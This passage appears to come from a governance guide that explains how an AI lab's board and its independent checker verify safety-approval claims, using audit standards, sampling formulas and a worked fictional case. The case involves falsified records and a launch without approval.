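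Directors are better placed than reviewers to see privileged legal advice. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the Delaware Court of Chancery explained that a company generally cannot use privilege to deny a director access to legal advice given to the board. There are exceptions, such as when the director and the company have openly become opponents.

One drawback of hiring a law firm to run the whole inquiry is that the company can often keep the findings confidential, as with OpenAI's WilmerHale review. If the board wants others to rely on the result, it should decide before the work starts what it will publish.

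Even with privilege, reviewers have good reason to fear that their written doubts will be read in court. Sutskever's memo and Murati's screenshots became evidence in a lawsuit, and Clovis's stockholders based their case on slides from board meetings. A lawyer might well advise the panel on B not to record that one member wanted an outside tester to try the filter first.

The usual reply is that a recorded disagreement helps an honest company, because it shows that people considered the risk. Blue Bell's silent minutes counted against its directors. But this reply works only if somebody answered the objection. A company that received a written warning and ignored it may be worse off in court than one that received none, so the lawyer's advice is not foolish. The panel can deal with this by recording its answer next to the dissent:

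One member wanted to wait for an outside test. The panel chose not to wait because the security team can tighten the filter within two days, but asked for the test by 30 April.

A later reader may still think the panel was wrong, but can see its reasons for going ahead and can check whether the test took place. If the panel can't write a convincing answer, it has learned something useful before the launch.

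### Will staff speak to a checker?

Some facts will reach a checker only if an employee mentions them. McCauley learned of the India test that way. Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers, but also warn that people may censor themselves when they know a review is under way.

OpenAI promised employee-like access for outside evaluators in September 2026, two months before it announced its first embedded assessors. Such access can let evaluators read internal documents and question the people who wrote them, but it can't make those people answer candidly, and the company still controls their pay, promotion and jobs.

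A promise of anonymity offers limited protection in a small team. If METR holds fifteen interviews and then reports a fault in one system, colleagues may easily guess who described it. A lab could make guessing harder and retaliation riskier with a few rules:

- The checker chooses whom to interview, and includes people who probably know nothing about the suspected fault.
- No manager or company lawyer attends unless the employee asks for one.
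- The checker keeps the names, and the lab receives only the findings.
- Confidentiality agreements state plainly that employees may speak to the checker.
- For a year after an interview, management needs the consent of the board's committee to dismiss the employee.

The last rule conflicts with the third, because management cannot ask for consent without knowing whom the checker interviewed. The committee's secretary could hold the list and compare it with every proposed dismissal in the teams under review. Managers would then have to submit all of those dismissals, including ones unrelated to safety. This would delay some legitimate decisions, and an employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could ask for an interview to gain protection. The committee should therefore use dated documents to check whether the reasons for the dismissal were on record before the interview.

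## Checking a claim step by step

On the morning of 23 March, the fictional lab's management shows the board its slide: "Features A, B and C passed safety review." The directors ask their checker, a former auditor who works only for the board, whether this is true. The checker has read-only access to the lab's systems and can ask an engineer for help.

### Eight steps from claim to report

| Step | Pass | Failure |
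|---|---|---|
| 1. Get the claim in writing | An executive signs a statement naming each feature, the model version and the date | The claim stays at "passed", or nobody will sign it |
| 2. Take the decision record from the system | The checker finds a signed record that agrees with the claim | The only copy comes from management, or there is no record |
| 3. Match the reviewed version to what is live | Model, instructions, tools, safeguards and users all match | One of them differs, and nobody signed a new decision |
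| 4. Confirm which criteria were in force | The framework version and pass limits predate the tests | Someone changed a limit after seeing the result |
| 5. Follow one result back to raw data and rerun part of it | The logs add up to the reported figure, and the rerun roughly agrees | Runs are missing, or the rerun gives a clearly different figure |
| 6. Ask a named reviewer directly | The reviewer describes the same evidence, decision and condition | The reviewer never saw the evidence or remembers another outcome |
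| 7. Test every condition | Logs show that the condition has held since launch | The only proof is a statement by the person responsible |
| 8. Report straight to the board | Directors read the checker's own text, with management's reply kept separate | Management shortens or softens the report first |

The slide is too vague to test, so the checker asks the executive who presented it to sign a more specific version: "The safety panel approved features A, B and C of version 4.1 before launch, and the lab has met every condition since." Auditors call a signed statement like this a written representation. The FRC's *ISA UK 500* (2025), the British standard on audit evidence, counts management's refusal to provide one as evidence too. Some executives will correct the claim before signing, which saves time.

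The checker opens the decision records personally because evidence that an auditor obtains directly is generally more reliable, according to *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's American standard on audit evidence. For similar reasons, the checker should get any outside tester's report directly from the tester. When a company passes on an outsider's electronic document, the PCAOB expects auditors to test whether the company modified it or to test the company's controls for handling it.

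In the third step, B's weights match the version that the panel reviewed, but its safeguard settings do not.

Auditors call the rerun in step 5 "reperformance". The capability report gives B's score as 46 of 200 hacking tasks, or 23%. The checker counts the successes in the 200 transcripts, and the engineer reruns 50 tasks chosen at random. A true rate of 23% would usually produce between 6 and 17 successes. If a broken server had made half the original tasks fail, the engineer should get about 23 successes. The engineer gets 12, so a fault that large is unlikely. Fifty tasks are too few to show whether the true rate is above or below 20%.

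An interview cannot replace these records. The FRC considers a written record made during a meeting more reliable than a later spoken account of it. But an interview can reveal what a reviewer didn't know. The checker interviews the panel chair alone and asks about the pass limit. The evaluation lead had raised it from 20% to 25% the night before the chair signed, and the chair had seen only the 25% figure.

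To verify the conditions, the checker needs the history of each setting as well as its present state, because someone may have switched on B's filter an hour earlier. In the last step, management may point out factual errors, and the checker decides whether to correct them. The report should list any changes that management requested.

### Testing in both directions

A lab may approve a feature without good evidence or release one without approval. Financial auditors look for similar faults by tracing records in opposite directions. To check whether a company has overstated its debts to suppliers, they can start from the recorded debts and look for invoices. To find debts the company left out, they start from unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements and later payments, and look for matching entries. The PCAOB's audit sampling standard, *AS 2315*, warns that auditors cannot detect omitted items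 by sampling the recorded ones.

| Start from | Look for | What it finds in version 4.1 | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed approvals | Evidence, met conditions and a matching live system | B's condition is not met | C, which has no approval to start from |
| List of live features | A signed decision or exemption for each one | C has neither | B's missing filter, if the checker stops at the signature |

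The checker could examine every approval the lab has signed and still not find C. The reverse test takes a few minutes, because the checker only has to look up three features.

Financial auditors can sometimes save work by testing an account in only one direction. GAO/CIGIE's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which US government auditors use, explains that in double-entry bookkeeping an error in one account affects at least one other, so testing the first can reveal an error in the second. A lab's approvals and launches aren't linked this way unless a release gate links them. The lab's checker should always test both directions, as the manual generally advises for a first audit.

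The reverse test depends on the accuracy of the list of live features, which the lab also produces. The checker can compare the list with release notes, price lists, customers' bills and the product itself. The checker should also write to each partner that launches features and ask which of the lab's models it is running. Auditors send similar letters to a company's customers to ask whether a contract has a secret side agreement. OpenAI's board might have learned about the test in India if a checker had written to Microsoft in late 2022.

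### How many approvals to check

A lab with hundreds of approvals may have to check a random sample. Here an approval is defective if its evidence is missing, a condition is unmet, or the live system differs from the one approved. If a share *v* of a very large number of approvals is defective, *n* random checks will find at least one with this probability:

**1 − (1 − v)ⁿ**

US food inspectors use the same formula, as FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020) explains. If 5% of approvals are defective, each check has a 95% chance of landing on a sound one. The chance that 59 checks find at least one defective approval is:

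**1 − 0.95⁵⁹ = 95%**

The number of checks needed rises quickly when defects are rare:

| Share defective | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |

Auditors use similar numbers. If an auditor can tolerate faults in 5% of cases, the PCAOB considers a sample of 60 with no faults good enough, while two or more faults may be too many. HUD OIG (2011), the inspector general of the US housing department, planned its compliance samples to allow no faults.

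A clean sample does not prove that every approval is sound. If a board checks 59 of a lab's 1,000 approvals at random and finds nothing wrong, as many as about 50 of the 1,000 could still be defective.

Most labs will have far fewer approvals to check, and the formula changes because each check uses up part of a small total. ASTM (2009), a standards body, treats this as a separate case. Suppose our fictional lab signed 40 approvals in the past year, 4 of them defective, and the checker examines 10. The checker misses all 4 only if every one of them is among the 30 left unchecked. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

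**1 − (30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37) = 70%**

With 20 checks, 20 approvals remain unchecked:

**1 − (20/40 × 19/39 × 18/38 × 17/37) = 95%**

For *N* approvals, *D* defective ones and *n* checks, the general formula is:

**1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)**

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric model, and PNNL's *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)* applies it to problems such as finding contamination. For the lab's 40 approvals it gives:

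| Defective approvals | 10 checks | 20 checks | 30 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 44% | 76% | 94% |
| 4 | 70% | 95% | 99.8% |

If one approval is defective, checking a random half of them has only a 50% chance of finding it. That may be acceptable for a feature that summarises documents, but not for one that could help with a cyberattack. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which the risk of missing a fault is not justified. Sampling formulas treat all approvals as equally important, so a lab should check the approval of every release that could cause severe harm and sample the rest.

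Suppose 8 of the 40 approvals are high-risk. The checker examines all 8, plus 12 of the other 32, for the same total of 20. If all 4 defective approvals are low-risk, the chance of finding at least one falls from 95% to 87%, but the checker is certain to examine every high-risk approval.

The checker should choose the sample with random numbers, because management might leave out awkward cases if it made the selection. If the file for a chosen approval is missing, auditors would normally count that as a fault instead of picking another approval. The checker can also examine approvals that look suspicious, but can't reliably generalize from those results to the rest. A forged record needs a wider inquiry even if it is the only fault in the sample, since the same person may have forged others.

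### Grading the findings

The checker grades each finding as critical, major or other, as Britain's drug inspectors do. For this lab, a finding is critical if a live feature lacks a valid approval or someone has falsified a record. It is major if the fault could have changed the decision or misled the board.

Homewood and colleagues describe a scale of compliant, partly compliant and noncompliant. B might count as partly compliant, because the panel did approve it. That grade sounds too reassuring, because business customers are using the feature without its main safeguard. The checker therefore reports each fault separately and does not average the grades.

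The report below, dated 24 March, fits on one page and can serve as a template.

The head of product signed this claim on 23 March: "The safety panel approved A, B and C before launch, and the lab has met every condition since."

**Answer:** True for A. False for B and C.

| Feature | Finding | Grade | Action needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The test report omits one software setting | Other | Add it as a late entry |
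| B | The filter has been off for business accounts since launch | Critical | Suspend B for those accounts |
| B | Two records claiming that the filter was on are false | Critical | Investigate |
| B | Someone raised the pass limit after the test, and the panel chair did not know | Major | Panel to decide again |
| B | There was no monitoring plan at launch | Major | Write one before B returns |
| B | Three genuine records reached the file late, one of them with a false date | Other | Label them correctly |
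| C | There is no decision or exemption | Critical | Withdraw C |
| All | The slide told the board that all three had passed | Major | Correct the minutes |

**Checked:** All three features in both directions; 50 of B's 200 test tasks; interviews with the panel chair and one other reviewer.

**Not checked:** Whether the hacking tasks are a good measure of danger; launches by partners.

**Management's reply:** "We accept the findings on B and C. We believed that B's review covered C."

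**Signed:** The board's checker. Management asked for no changes.

The example audit finding by Gomez and colleagues also has columns for the impact, management's response (with a due date) and the person responsible. These columns are useful for following up, but adding them would push this report onto a second page.

### What the board does

The board accepts A. It pauses B for business accounts until the security team shows that the filter works on all of them. Consumers have had the filter since launch, so the board lets them keep B for four days while the panel reconsiders. A more cautious board would have paused B for everyone, because the panel approved B without knowing that it had failed its original test.

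The lab withdraws C entirely, including the models that 12 business customers have already trained with it. Otherwise those customers would keep using models that nobody at the lab has reviewed. The board also asks its lawyers whether the lab must report the week without a filter as a safety incident.

The secretary keeps management's claim in the minutes of 23 March, because the directors heard it, and adds a dated correction. If the secretary instead replaced "passed" with "not reviewed", a later reader would think the board had known about C from the start.

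Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company decide before a review which failures will delay which actions. This makes it harder to excuse a fault for the sake of an important launch. In their version, the company can choose which findings it agrees with, and they warn that it may rush an inadequate fix to go ahead. To avoid both problems, our lab's board decides which findings stand, and the checker tests each fix before a feature returns.

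On 27 March the panel approves B again, and the record now includes both test outcomes, a failure at the 20% limit and a pass at 25%. The evaluation lead had raised the limit because the security team thought some tasks were too easy, and messages from 6 March confirm this. The reason was defensible, but the evaluation lead should have told the panel. Business customers get B back on 2 April. The security team searches their requests from the missing week, finds nine that the filter would have blocked, and suspends one account.

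The investigation into the false records ends on 20 April. The system's logs link both records to the product manager's account, and the product manager admits writing them. The safety office had asked for six missing records the evening before the board meeting, and the product manager had assumed that the filter was on. The head of product had seen a complete file and believed it. The lab dismisses the product manager, and the safety office now sends its reminders on launch day. The panel finally reviews C and approves it on the condition that the lab screens customers' training data. The checker confirms that the screening works before C goes live again.

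### Questions for a director without technical training

A director doesn't need to understand the hacking tasks to notice a weak answer.

| Question | Answer that needs a follow-up |
|---|---|
| What is the decision number for each feature that is live today? | "They were all part of the same review." |
| What conditions did the reviewers set, and who outside the product team checked them? | "The product team confirmed that everything was in place." |
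| Did anyone change a pass limit after seeing a result? | "We refined the criteria during the process." |
| Who disagreed, and what did the panel reply? | "There was broad agreement." |
| How do you know that the list of live features is complete? | "It comes from the product team." |
| Who chose the records that you examined? | "Management sent us a representative selection." |
| What did you ask for and not receive? | "Nothing that affects the conclusion." |

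Any of these answers may be honest. Each leaves out a name, number or document that the director can then ask for.

### An hour, a day or a month

| Time | What the checker can do | Result for version 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| An hour | Match live features to decision numbers, read the conditions and look up the settings | C has no decision, and B's filter is off for businesses |
| A day | Check the criteria and the dates of new records, trace one result, rerun a few tasks and interview two reviewers | The pass limit moved, and two records are false |
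| A month | Test the list of live features, sample the year's approvals and complete an investigation | The product manager wrote the false records |

The checker had the first row's results before the board meeting ended on 23 March. An hour's work on the morning of 16 March would have prevented the launch of C, and of B for business accounts.

A full audit takes much longer. Gomez and colleagues estimate that even a rapid assurance review takes six to eight weeks, and their sample audit plan allows 100 days to audit one set of cyber capability tests. If releases come three weeks apart, a month-long review of one release will end after the next has launched.

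A lab can deal with this by doing the one-hour check before every launch and the one-day check before any launch that could cause severe harm. The month's work can run continuously and cover several releases, since many faults carry over from one to the next. For example, if the lab's software leaves business accounts out of new filters by default, version 4.2 will have the same problem. Staff may improve their habits only while they expect a review. Homewood and colleagues point out that this is a drawback of regularly scheduled reviews but can be an advantage when a review comes before a release.

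In April, our checker examines the 8 high-risk approvals and a random 12 of the other 32. Besides B, one low-risk approval has a condition with no proof that anyone met it. At that rate, two or three of the 32 would have the same problem, so the checker spends another week on the remaining 20. The checker also looks for any case in which the safety framework stopped or changed a release, a test that Gomez and colleagues recommend. If there were none in a year, the directors would have reason to ask whether the panel ever rejects anything, though the releases might all have been safe.
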